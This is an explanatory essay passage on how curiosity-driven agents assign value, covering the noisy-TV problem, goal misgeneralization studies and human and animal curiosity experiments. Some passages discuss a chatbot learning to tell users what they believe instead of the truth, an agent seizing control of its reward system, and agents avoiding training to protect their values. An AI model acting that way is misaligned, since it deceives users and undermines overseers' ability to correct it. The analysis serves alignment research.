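Then the robot comes across a noisy TV. The pictures are surprising and unfamiliar but contain nothing to understand. The robot values the TV at 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, even though it never saw pure noise in training and so was never rewarded for watching it. This happens whether the designer was rewarding surprise or learning progress, because both formulas have produced the same rewards so far.

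Now suppose training includes noise as well as discoveries. Under a progress reward, the TV earns 0. The robot expected 0.8, so the error is −0.8, which lowers surprise to 0.3 and unfamiliarity to 0.18. Coming to understand was not active, so it stays at 0.2. At the next discovery, the robot expects 0.68 and receives 1, so all three values rise. Over many episodes, noise repeatedly lowers the values of surprise and unfamiliarity, while discoveries repeatedly raise the value of coming to understand. The values settle only when they add up to 1 for a discovery and 0 for noise, which leaves coming to understand with the entire value and the other two with none.

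A surprise reward that also gives 1 for noise has the opposite effect. The robot expects 0.8 from the TV and receives 1, so the values of surprise and unfamiliarity rise. The next discovery then brings less reward than the robot expected, and all three values fall. The value of understanding ends at 0, because discoveries bring no more reward than noise does. Surprise and unfamiliarity share the reward in proportion to their saliences.

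| Training | Surprise | Unfamiliarity | Coming to understand | Value of pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discoveries only, either reward | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Discoveries and noise, progress reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Discoveries and noise, surprise reward | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 1 |

The reward formula therefore determines which concept the agent comes to value only if training includes cases where some of the concepts occur without the others. Without such cases, a designer who switched from a surprise reward to a progress reward would get the same robot.

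The correction can be slow. If the robot in this example alternates between noise and discoveries under a progress reward, the credit given to understanding takes about 35 episodes of each to reach 0.9. If only one episode in a hundred is noise, this takes about 2,500 episodes, 25 of them noise. During most of that time the robot predicts its rewards almost perfectly, so a designer who looked only at the average error would think it had finished learning.

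It also matters where the noise comes from. Suppose that all the noise in training came from one screen, and that the robot has a concept of that screen with a salience of 0.5. Under a progress reward, the screen's value becomes −0.61, which exactly cancels the combined value of 0.61 that surprise and unfamiliarity keep. The robot has learned to ignore that screen, but it would still value noise from any other source at 0.61. Gershman describes the same effect in animals, where a cue that signals the absence of an expected reward gains a negative value.

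### How well the rule fits animals

An experiment that Eelen describes has almost the same design as the three rows of the table. Three groups of animals received a shock after cues A and B appeared together. In the robot's case, A corresponds to understanding, and B to surprise and unfamiliarity. In one group, B also appeared alone without a shock, just as noise brings no reward under a progress formula. In another, B also appeared alone and was followed by a shock, just as noise brings a reward under a surprise formula. The third group received only A and B together. A had preceded the same number of shocks in every group, but the animals' response to it depended on how much it helped them predict the shock beyond what they could predict from B.

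The Rescorla–Wagner rule also makes some wrong predictions. Jones and Pearce (2014), in *The fate of redundant cues*, compared two kinds of cue that gave rats no useful information. A blocked cue always came before sugar water, but only alongside another cue that already predicted it. An irrelevant cue came before sugar water half the time, and the cue that accompanied it showed when. If all the cues are equally salient, the rule gives the blocked cue no value and the irrelevant cue a third of the full value. But averaged over two tests, the rats responded more to the blocked cue. The difference was clear in the first test and absent in the second, though earlier experiments with rats, pigeons and people had also found it.

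This result suggests that blocking is less complete than the rule implies. If the robot forms a concept of understanding late, after all the credit has gone to surprise and unfamiliarity, that concept might still gain some value because a reward always accompanies it. The exact figures in the worked example are therefore not very reliable. The general pattern is better supported, since animals do give less credit to a cue when it appears without its partner and the outcome doesn't follow.

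### What a nonlinear learner could do

The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives each concept a separate value and adds the values together. A neural network can combine concepts in other ways. For example, it could learn to multiply surprise by understanding, so that surprise is worth something only if understanding follows. This network would predict a reward of 1 for every discovery, as the linear model does, but value pure noise at 0. Another network could fit the same discoveries and value noise at 1. Training on discoveries alone doesn't determine which of these the agent will learn, so 0.8 is only one of the possible answers.

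A network might also give nearly all the credit to one feature. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows this in a small network that had to sort points into two classes. In one arrangement, the network needed both the horizontal and vertical positions of the points, and it learned to use both. When the points were shifted slightly so that horizontal position was enough by itself, the network ignored vertical position. Much as in blocking, once the network gets an example right using the feature it learned faster, the example provides little signal for learning anything else. If surprise is the easiest feature to learn, a network trained only on discoveries might value surprise at close to 1 and understanding at close to 0.

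Contrasting cases also help a nonlinear learner, but they guarantee less. A linear model that has to give 1 to discoveries and 0 to noise has only one solution once its concepts and saliences are fixed. A flexible network could find many solutions, including one that memorises the particular noise from training. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, the second part of the series *Advanced Intro to AI Alignment*, raises the possibility that the value function learns a messy collection of patterns that happen to predict reward but correspond to no human concept. In that case, the question of whether the agent values surprise or understanding might have no clear answer.

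### The reward as something to want

Adding noise to training can separate understanding from surprise, but not from the reward itself. Under a progress reward, the robot is rewarded when, and only when, it comes to understand something. If it has a concept of its own reward, that concept fits every episode at least as well as understanding does. If the two concepts are equally salient and the robot has both from the start, the Rescorla–Wagner rule gives each 0.5. Only an episode with one but not the other, such as an insight that brings no reward or a fault that issues a reward without new understanding, could distinguish them.

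Blocking provides some protection here. A robot probably learns about cellars and surprises before it learns that it has a reward signal. If it predicts its rewards well by then, the concept of reward can gain little credit, because little prediction error is left.

That protection depends on the earlier concepts staying accurate, and a designer's formula rarely measures exactly what the designer had in mind. *What Values May an AI Learn?* gives the example of a chatbot trained on human ratings. The chatbot might first learn to value honesty, because people mark down statements they can see are false. But some falsehoods go unnoticed and earn good ratings, and some true statements earn bad ones. "Say what the user believes" therefore predicts the ratings better than "say what is true", and it is about as simple, so it would replace honesty as what the chatbot values. The same can happen with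 a curiosity reward. If the formula sometimes registers progress when the agent has learned nothing, "whatever makes my measured progress go up" will predict the reward better than "understanding". The agent could then easily come to value the measurement itself.

### Testing the argument

The argument that an agent could come to want the wrong thing depends on several premises, and some are stronger than others.

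The weakest assumption is that surprise and understanding always occur together, which is true of few real environments. A robot in a house will encounter some noise without anyone arranging it, such as static, dripping taps and rain on the windows. If the robot overvalues noise, it will also seek it out. Under a progress reward, it will then learn that noise brings no reward, so the mistake tends to correct itself. Undervaluing something may last longer, because the robot will avoid it and never learn its real value.

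This correction works only for kinds of noise that the robot can reach during training, such as the noise on a television. The robot can't try out a machine that it will only be able to invent years later, and cases like this may matter most for a capable planner.

Another premise, which seems plausible early in training, is that the agent may lack the right concept when it needs it. An agent can register surprise as soon as a prediction fails, but to notice progress it must compare how well it predicts now with how well it predicted before. Suppose the robot starts with no concept of progress and trains only on discoveries. The values of surprise and unfamiliarity then reach 0.625 and 0.375. By the time the robot forms the concept of progress, it already predicts the reward correctly, so the learning rule assigns the new concept no value. But if the robot later encounters noise under a progress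 reward, the old values predict the reward incorrectly, and the value of understanding can still rise to 1. Forming the concept late does lasting harm only if contrasting cases are also missing. Which concepts form late is also hard to judge, because what is simple for a network to learn may not be what seems simple to a person.

The most serious objection is that enough training should make the value function match the reward, whichever concept gains credit first. Byrnes accepts in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) that training pushes an agent's desires ever closer to the reward function, including its errors and loopholes. If the objection is right, the division of credit is temporary, and a designer who wants to know what the agent will value should look at the reward formula.

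Byrnes replies in *The technical alignment problem* that a perfect match between the agent's value function and the reward would be a disaster. An agent that correctly predicted the reward from every plan would also correctly predict the reward from breaking into its own reward system and setting the reward to its maximum. No other plan would score higher, so the agent would try to carry it out. If the match is imperfect, the agent will misjudge at least some plans, and we still need to know which concepts received the credit. Byrnes concludes that each change in the agent's values should be judged by whether it brings them closer to what the designer intended, and that some changes that improve the agent's predictions move its values further away.

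This reply shows that if the match became perfect, the agent would want control of its reward, and that a designer who hoped for an agent that loves understanding would be disappointed whether or not the match became perfect. It doesn't show that training will fall short of a perfect match. In practice, though, a match on every conceivable plan seems out of reach, because the agent can think of plans unlike anything it has been rewarded for.

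Training may also stop changing the agent's values before they match the reward. A designer might halt training early to avoid loopholes, although Byrnes doubts that this alone would work, since the agent may learn the wrong concept first. The agent might also protect its own values. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes so that he wouldn't become addicted, and an agent that understood its own training could avoid experiences for the same reason. For example, a robot that loved surprise might avoid any lesson that would teach it to prefer understanding. Byrnes regards this as a strong default for agents with long-range goals, but not an inevitable one, since people are often glad that their desires have changed. An agent that did fix its values would keep the ones it had at the time, which could depend on the order in which it learned things or on the random numbers used to start training.

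## What animals, people and trained agents turn out to pursue

Researchers have tested what artificial agents learn to pursue by rewarding one thing that always comes with another, then separating the two to see which the agent follows. They have done this with coins, corners and coloured lines. None of the studies described here trained an agent on a curiosity reward and then tested whether it valued newness, surprise or understanding. The closest is the maze experiment in which Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave trained agents false visit counts. The agents followed the counts, but the experiment didn't separate newness from surprise or understanding.

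Most studies of curiosity in people and animals compare formulas by how well they predict behaviour, which doesn't show what the learner values. Suppose the house robot always enters the room it has visited least. A newness formula would predict every move, even if the robot valued only its charger and was looking for it in the rooms it had searched least.

### Coins, corners and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to show experimentally that an agent can keep its skills in a new setting but use them to pursue the wrong goal. One agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which it has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and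 ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. Another agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept going to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese.

The reward was correct in both games. The agents went wrong because reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had always earned the same points in training. A robot that trains only on discoveries could make a similar mistake, because every surprise it encounters in training comes with understanding.

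In a third game, the agent collected keys and earned a reward each time it used one to open a chest. Chests were twice as common as keys in training, so every key was useful. In the test, keys were twice as common as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to pursue keys because it succeeded in collecting keys more often than in opening chests. Similarly, a robot rewarded for learning progress might come to pursue puzzlement, which is more common than insight, and go on collecting puzzles it has no prospect of solving.

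The CoinRun agent had both a policy and a value function, and the researchers also ran the value function on 950 images from the game. Its estimates were much higher near the end of a level and peaked when the agent was touching the end wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An agent acting on its value function would have stayed at the wall or come back to it, but this one went straight through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

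So the agent valued the wall if we go by its value function, but moving right if we go by its behaviour. The two can differ less in the kind of agent Byrnes describes, because it uses its value function to choose plans. When an agent has a separate policy, researchers who know what the value function favours still have to check what the agent does.

### Colour, shape or something else

Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of the 102 trials in which it could reach the gem without crossing the red line. This suggests the agent had learned to seek a colour rather than a shape.

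In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version of the maze and reached a different conclusion. An agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, which give the brightness of red, green and blue at every point. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid alone. Which one it uses is arbitrary and makes no difference in training.

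The grid an agent relies on affects what it does in the test. A green line doesn't show up in the red grid, so an agent that relies on red sees only the yellow gem and goes there. An agent that relies on green sees both objects, and may go to the line because it has the familiar shape. The researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting state and the training mazes. Many preferred the green line, and others preferred the yellow gem. Some of these agents seem to care about shape and others about colour, but the main difference may be which grid they learned to use.

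The explanation is incomplete. If it were complete, an agent's choice between a red and a green line should predict its choice between a red line and a yellow gem, but the first choice accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second. The maze was also very simple, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that agents trained on richer scenes might learn real preferences for colour or shape.

The experimenters asked whether agents preferred colour or shape, but much of the answer lay in a feature they hadn't listed. Asking whether a curious agent values newness or surprise could likewise miss what it values, perhaps rapid change on its camera. Testing one agent may also reveal little about the next. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still solving the mazes well, and it differed from the others only in its random seed.

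### How rare the separating cases can be

Most of these agents never trained on cases where pursuing the right goal and pursuing the wrong one required different behavior. When Langosco and colleagues added such cases by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, their agents became much better at pursuing it.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents on three maze games and varied the share of levels that separated the intended goal from the wrong one, from one in ten down to one in 100,000. In a game with cheese usually in the corner, and in a version of keys and chests, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated the two goals. In the third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

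They also prove why a wrong goal can survive. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner may score 0 in those levels, but this lowers its average by at most 0.01. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it can stop with this agent. More generally, the wrong goal can survive whenever

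α ≤ ε

where α is the share of separating levels and ε is the shortfall that training leaves uncorrected. The theorem shows that this can happen, not that it will.

This is less encouraging than the worked example with noise, where one noisy episode in a hundred was eventually enough because the learner kept correcting its errors however small they became. Real training ends, and in the dish game, training ordinary agents for substantially longer made them only slightly more reliable.

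Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing the training levels by regret, which is the best score possible in a level minus the score the agent gets:

regret = V(best) − V(agent)

The corner-seeking agent has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it isn't. A second program finds levels with high regret and trains the agent on them, so the agent keeps facing levels where its goal is wrong. The method is called minimax regret because training aims to make the agent's worst regret as small as possible. The researchers prove that an agent within ε of the best result on this measure is also within ε of the best possible score on any mixture of the same levels.

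The method produced cheese-seeking agents in the corner game when 1% of levels separated the goals. The most advanced version, which could edit levels and was given the best score for each, was highly reliable in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. But when that version had to estimate the best score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. The program also can't repeat a separating level that it can't find or create.

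Curiosity would add two difficulties. The best score a robot can get from the puzzle box depends on what it already knows, so that score changes as the robot learns. The method also needs the reward to be correct in the separating cases. For a learning-progress reward, those cases include noise, where a rough measure of progress is most likely to be wrong.

### Language models with a curiosity bonus

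Developers also use curiosity rewards to train language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists novelty and curiosity bonuses among the main ways to make these models explore. Training on mathematics typically rewards only a correct final answer, so a model may settle early on a narrow range of approaches and miss better ones.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems and gave it a bonus for answers it considered unlikely:

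B = −average over t of log π(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

Here q is the question, oₜ is the word or part of a word at position t in the answer, and π is the probability the model gave it. The formula looks like the one for surprise, but it applies to the model's own answer rather than to an event in the world. The bonus favours answers unlike those the model usually gives, so it is closer to a reward for newness.

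The researchers capped the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward, because the model might otherwise have learned to write strange, wrong answers. With the bonus, its average score on four sets of problems rose from 48.2 to 50.6. On one hard set, the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%.

With the bonus, the model also stayed more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. In ordinary training, this difference was present early on but gradually disappeared. The formula helps explain the effect, because it gave correct answers a larger bonus when they were unusual and wrong answers a smaller one when the model was confident in them.

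These gains depended on reducing the bonus. When Dai and colleagues kept it at full strength throughout, the average score was 48.2, the same as with no bonus, and the variety of the model's output kept fluctuating. The best results came from a strong bonus early on, followed by an abrupt cut. If the model had come to value unusual answers for their own sake, it might have kept seeking them after the cut. The researchers measured accuracy, variety and confidence, but we can't tell from those whether it did. The model also had no value function to inspect, because the training method adjusted its behaviour directly.

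Another version added a value function with up to 16 separate outputs and gave the model a bonus where they disagreed. With 16 outputs, the average score rose from 46.5 to 48.6. The disagreement shrank during training and was smaller on the training problems than on others, so this bonus also behaved like a measure of newness.

Older curiosity formulas are hard to apply to language models. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) points out that counting doesn't suit the huge range of possible answers, and that rewards based on prediction error need extra networks. Dai and colleagues tried counting answers by bin, but most fell into the same or neighbouring bins. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds a term for the model's uncertainty about what to write next, which encourages longer chains of reasoning. This isn't strictly a curiosity reward, and longer reasoning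 is no evidence that the model values exploring.

### A random branch in a network of pictures

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave people something like a noisy TV. The 57 participants clicked through a network of pictures, choosing one of three disks below each picture to move to the next. They knew the network contained three prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to find a prize five times. A branch off the path to the prizes led to 50 pictures that followed one another at random, though one disk always led back out.

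In practice, each person could reach only one of the prizes. Some found 2 francs and knew that better prizes existed, while others found 4 francs and had no financial reason to look further. The 2-franc group kept returning to the random branch and searched for as long in the fifth round as in the second. The 4-franc group explored less, but some of them still spent time in the random branch. People in every group could draw much of the network afterwards, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path correctly, so they weren't simply lost.

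The researchers then compared four simulated learners. One sought newness, one surprise, one information gain, and one nothing beyond the prizes. They fitted each learner to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. Newness best explained most people's choices, followed by information gain. The newness-seeking learner predicted more than 40% of clicks in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

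Information gain fits people's behaviour less well because it fades in the random branch, while people's interest lasted. Surprise also predicts lasting interest in that branch, so the case against it depends on finer details of behaviour. Across 43 measures, such as the share of time people spent in the branch, the newness-seeking learner matched people most closely overall.

Participants who kept choosing rarely seen pictures may have enjoyed fresh pictures, or they may have been looking for a better prize where they had looked least. The search for a better prize is a good explanation for people who had found 2 francs but a poor one for those who had found 4. The 4-franc group's continued exploration is therefore better evidence that people value something about exploring for its own sake. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare this exploration to endless scrolling on social media. But their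 learner has about 30 adjustable parameters, and they describe it as a summary of people's choices that may not reflect the true mental process.

Surprise may also affect behaviour without being something people want. In the model proposed in *Novelty is not surprise*, an earlier study from the same group, newness guides exploration while surprise adjusts how fast a person learns. A strong reaction to a failed prediction is therefore weak evidence that the person wanted to be surprised.

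### Choosing what to learn

The network of pictures gave people little sense of whether they were improving. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, used a task in which people could tell. They asked 382 people to guess which of two foods various cartoon monsters liked, and told them after every guess whether they were right. Three of the four families of monsters followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth chose its food at random. After some practice, people made 250 guesses and could switch families whenever they liked. About half of them knew that a test would follow, and the others had no instructions about learning.

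The researchers modelled the appeal of each family as

U = w₁ × PC + w₂ × LP

PC is the share of correct answers in the person's last 15 guesses about that family, and LP is the change in that share between the earlier and later parts of the 15. The weights w₁ and w₂ show how much each matters to that person. For about 71% of the people who expected a test and 74% of the others, this formula fitted better than one with only PC, one with only LP, or random choice. PC and LP still mattered when the formula included a term for familiarity.

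People guided mainly by learning progress spent less of their time on the random family than people guided mainly by a preference for low scores. They were also more likely to master all three learnable families (64% against 35%). This is good evidence that many people can notice their own progress and use it to choose what to do.

It is weaker evidence that people in general want progress. The average weight on LP was only 0.08 in the group with no instructions and 0.06 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.64. So many people probably had a negative weight, meaning they moved away from families on which they were improving. The measure is also noisy. If someone guesses blindly 15 times, their success rates in the first seven and last eight guesses will typically differ by about 20 percentage points by chance. So part of what the formula counts as progress may be lucky guesses.

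People's goals mattered too. Those who expected a test spent 37% of their guesses on the random family, compared with 23% for the others. They may have thought their poor results showed a gap in their knowledge that they needed to close before the test. A formula that rewards low scores would predict this behaviour, although these people probably wanted to do well.

Other studies also find a mixture. Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, let people move freely between environments with partly predictable sequences. People were more likely to stay where they were making more progress. Both expected progress and the newness of what they saw influenced where they went next. Such results are hard to compare because the theory of learning progress doesn't specify one way to calculate it, as *The Curious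 U* notes.

The conflict between newness and progress may come partly from how the experiments were set up. Gruaz and colleagues found in simulations that the best signal to follow depends on the environment and the purpose of exploring. Seeking information gain was usually best for finding every place and building an accurate model, while seeking newness was best for visiting all places evenly. Agents that sought both did nearly as well as possible on all three goals. People may likewise respond to several signals and rely on whichever suits the task, in which case no single signal drives human curiosity.

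### Paying for news that changes nothing

An animal that gives up food for information it can't use seems to value the information for its own sake. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) offered six starlings two options. One gave food half the time, and the birds had to wait ten seconds to find out whether they would get it. The other gave food only a fifth of the time, but a signal immediately showed whether food was coming. The birds could do nothing with this information, yet they chose the second option 99.9% of the time. They still almost always chose it when the researchers lowered its chance of food to 10%, and so gave up 80% of the food they could have had.

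The starlings understood the signals. When they could choose between them directly, they usually picked the one that meant food was coming over one that left the outcome uncertain, and they almost never picked the one that meant no food.

But Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the preference by how the birds count waiting time, without assuming that they like to know things. In the wild, a bird that sees its prey escape gives up the chase and loses no more time. If starlings count only the time they spend waiting while food is still possible, the informative option gives one meal for every ten seconds of waiting, and the other gives one for every twenty. The informative option therefore seems better however rarely it gives food. This account also predicts that the signal should lose its appeal if it comes too late to save time, and the birds showed no strong preference for the informative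 option when the signal came just before the food.

Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, measured how much reward people and monkeys would give up to learn a gamble's result early. The 565 human participants chose between gambles for small sums, some of which came with an early signal of the result. People knew that the signal couldn't change what they won, but they gave up an average of 1 cent for it, or 17% of the average expected winnings. One of the four monkeys gave up a similar proportion of its juice. In the monkeys' lateral habenula, a small and ancient brain structure, many neurons tracked the combined value of juice and information, and a weak electric current there changed the animals' choices as if it had made an offer less valuable. The monkeys thus seem to value information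 and juice on the same scale.

It is less clear what the buyers valued. People paid 1.06 cents for the signal when the outcome was uncertain, which fits a wish to resolve uncertainty, but they also paid 0.72 cents when the outcome was already certain. About two-thirds of the price therefore seems to have been for something other than information. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that people who paid when the outcome was certain may have wanted confirmation that the money would reach them.

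Animals may simply like to see a signal they associate with food. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* (Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues, 2022) reviews older experiments in which pigeons didn't keep working for information when the only signal left was the one for no food. That signal resolves the uncertainty just as well as the food signal, so a bird that valued knowing for its own sake should have kept working.

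In *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb (2016) separated two monkeys' desire to resolve uncertainty from their desire to see a sign that juice was coming. A first picture signalled a 0%, 50% or 100% chance of juice. A second picture, hidden behind one of three white shapes, showed whether juice would come, and the monkey could uncover it by holding its gaze on the right shape. Searching had no effect on the juice. A monkey that wanted only to resolve uncertainty would search only after the 50% picture, while one that wanted only to see the sign for juice would search most after the 100% picture.

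Both monkeys searched most after the picture that signaled a 50% chance of juice, but they also searched much more after the 100% picture than after the 0% one. One monkey skipped the search on 8.6% of trials when juice was uncertain and 12% when it was guaranteed. The other skipped it on 56.5% and 63%. Daddaoua and colleagues conclude that the monkeys wanted both to resolve uncertainty and to see the good sign. Doubt about the first picture can't easily explain why they searched when juice was guaranteed, because the 0% picture was just as reliable and prompted much less searching.

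## If the agent values newness or unpredictability itself

Suppose the house robot has finished training, can now plan well, and has come to value either newness or unpredictability for its own sake. A robot that values newness wants situations it has rarely or never met, while one that values unpredictability wants its predictions to fail. Either desire would have led the robot to the cellar during training.

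A robot that values newness would be content with the meter in the cellar, as long as the robot counts each number as new, while one that values unpredictability would go to the coin screen in the study and stay there. *Novelty is not surprise* makes the same distinction for people. Someone who seeks newness prefers rarely visited places, even when sure of what comes next.

Something very dull, such as a catalogue of every possible wallpaper pattern, could supply the robot with endless newness as well as the meter does. But the robot may have learned a broader concept, such as "a kind of thing I haven't met". It would then count the whole meter as one thing, which would stop being new within a minute. It would want new kinds of animals, machines and accidents, which take more effort to find or make.

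An agent can plan to be wrong, because knowing the odds is different from knowing the outcome. The robot can be certain that a coin is fair without knowing how the next toss will land, so it can rank its plans by how much surprise it expects from each. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that an agent rewarded for surprise will seek the most random events in its environment even if its model of them is perfect.

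### Agents with a remote control

Burda and colleagues tested this in a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. With only that reward, it never found the goal. With an added reward for surprise, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent one more action, which changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although agents that trained for long enough sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

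In *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) use a similar TV to separate surprise from newness. Their TV has a limited number of channels, each with its own show, and every press of the remote picks one at random. Once the agent has seen all the shows, none of them is new, but it still can't tell which will come next. An agent rewarded for surprise would keep pressing the remote, while one rewarded for seeing things that aren't in its memory would eventually look elsewhere.

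Things other than a TV can also distract an agent rewarded for surprise. In another maze, such an agent carried a laser-like gadget that was useless for its task. Savinov and Lillicrap found that it kept firing the gadget at the walls instead of searching for the goal. The effect of each shot was predictable in principle, but predicting it required more knowledge of physics than the agent had.

An agent's own controls can also act as a noisy TV. In their separate work on random networks, Burda and colleagues had agents play Montezuma's Revenge with a controller that sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the one the agent had chosen. An agent rewarded for surprise kept crossing back and forth between two rooms because it could never predict whether its next step would take it across. It scored 400 on average, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity reward and 8,152 for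 one with the random-network reward for newness.

An agent attracted to the unpredictable can also score so well at a game that it seems to want to play well. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* describes an agent that played a bowling game better than agents trained on the score. It probably did so because the scoreboard flashed after each strike in a way that was hard to predict. In Pong, the same kind of agent tried to prolong the game rather than win it.

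The random-network reward can still draw an agent to a noisy TV, although OpenAI also described it as "immune to the noisy-TV problem". The network's task leaves out the randomness, but each frame of static is still a new picture. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares an agent that has this reward with a goal-directed agent that doesn't. The agent with the reward spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the room with the TV. The changing picture expanded the maze to 371 distinct states, and this agent covered 91% of them, compared with 36% for the goal-directed agent. The TV affected how it spent its time more than its success rate, which fell by about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent. Modirshanechi and colleagues found that people can also be drawn to noise for its newness, as they were to the random branch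 in the study's network of pictures.

### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues also noticed that once their newness-seeking agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept playing with things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Its behavior in Pitfall! was similar. The researchers suggest this is because dangerous situations are hard to get into, so the agent had experienced few of them compared with safe ones.

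If they are right, an agent can seek out danger without valuing it, because danger is rare. This could matter in a real house, where many of the rarest situations are ones the owners work to prevent, such as a flood or a fire. A robot that valued new kinds of situation would have a reason to try each of these at least once. It would have that reason even if the flood were predictable, though after a few floods it would move on. A robot that valued unpredictability might not try a flood at all if it could predict where the water would go.

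The agent's behavior around the skulls is only weak evidence of what it valued. The researchers offer their explanation tentatively, from watching it play. The agent was also still receiving the newness reward, so it may have been doing whatever earned the most reward at the time.

### Rewards that give nothing for noise

Since then, many researchers have tried to stop noise from earning a reward. Mavor-Parker and colleagues have the agent predict both each outcome and how random it will be, and subtract the predicted randomness from the reward. Their agent could explore grid mazes of four and six rooms even when one of its actions switched on a noisy TV. The same TV trapped an agent rewarded for ordinary prediction error.

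But the correction takes time to learn. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* tested it on pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by an identical 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The corrected reward fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 400 training steps. Until then, the random pairs earned more reward and would have attracted an agent.

The paper's own method, learning progress monitoring, took about 150 steps and treated both kinds of pair alike from the start. One of its two networks predicts what the agent will see next, and the other estimates how large the first network's error would have been before its latest round of training. The reward is the difference between that estimate and the current error, so it disappears when training no longer reduces the error.

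The researchers then tried the method in a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, the agent saw a random photograph whenever it chose to stand idle. Agents trained with learning progress monitoring visited more of the maze than any other agents in both versions, averaging 1,434 and 1,340 places.

A curiosity reward that resists noise may lead an agent to explore less when there is no noise. In a test called Mountain Car, an agent drives a car around a valley. The researchers added a control that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. Without this control, learning progress monitoring covered 76.5% of the possible positions and speeds, while a well-known form of surprise reward covered 91%. With it, they covered 67% and 13%, respectively.

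*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) similarly rewards the agent for its current prediction error minus an estimate of the error that will remain when it has learned all it can. A second network, the critic, learns to make this estimate. This is easier than the world-model's task, because the critic only has to learn how hard each thing is to predict, not what will happen.

They tested the method on a grid of 30 by 30 squares, each with a screen of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each square always showed the same pattern, while in the right half the pixels changed at random on every visit. After the agent had taken 35,000 steps, the researchers measured how well its world-model predicted the screens in the left half. A model that predicted halfway between black and white for every pixel would have an error of 7.07. The table gives the average over five runs.

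| What earned the reward | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Surprise | 7.11 |
| Newness of the picture (random network) | 6.84 |
| Newness of the square (visit count) | 5.59 |
| Drop in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Nothing: the agent wandered at random | 2.35 |
| Newness of the square (random network) | 2.22 |
| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

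The agent rewarded for surprise moved into the random half within the first few thousand steps and stayed there, so its model of the other half was no better than a guess. Both random-network agents were rewarded for newness, but the one that measured the newness of the picture was drawn to the noise, while the one that measured the newness of the square was not. A simple reward for progress did worse than random wandering, because the change in error after a single update is a very noisy measure of progress. The agent with the critic spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half.

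In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for disagreement between several models, but reduce the reward for any step in a plan that would mostly repeat what earlier steps had already tested. Otherwise, an agent can plan to visit the same corner where the models disagree fifteen times and count the full reward each time. They compared methods on three grid-world tasks with noise that depended on the agent's actions. Methods that didn't use several models dropped to almost no successes, while their method and an older one based on disagreement kept succeeding.

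Disagreement does not always work, though. In *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024), an agent could carry its TV through a maze and watch white noise whenever it chose. An agent with a disagreement reward did no better than one with no curiosity reward. Only the paper's own method, which rewards an agent for new kinds of surprise, did better, with an average result of 0.9 against 0.85 without a curiosity reward.

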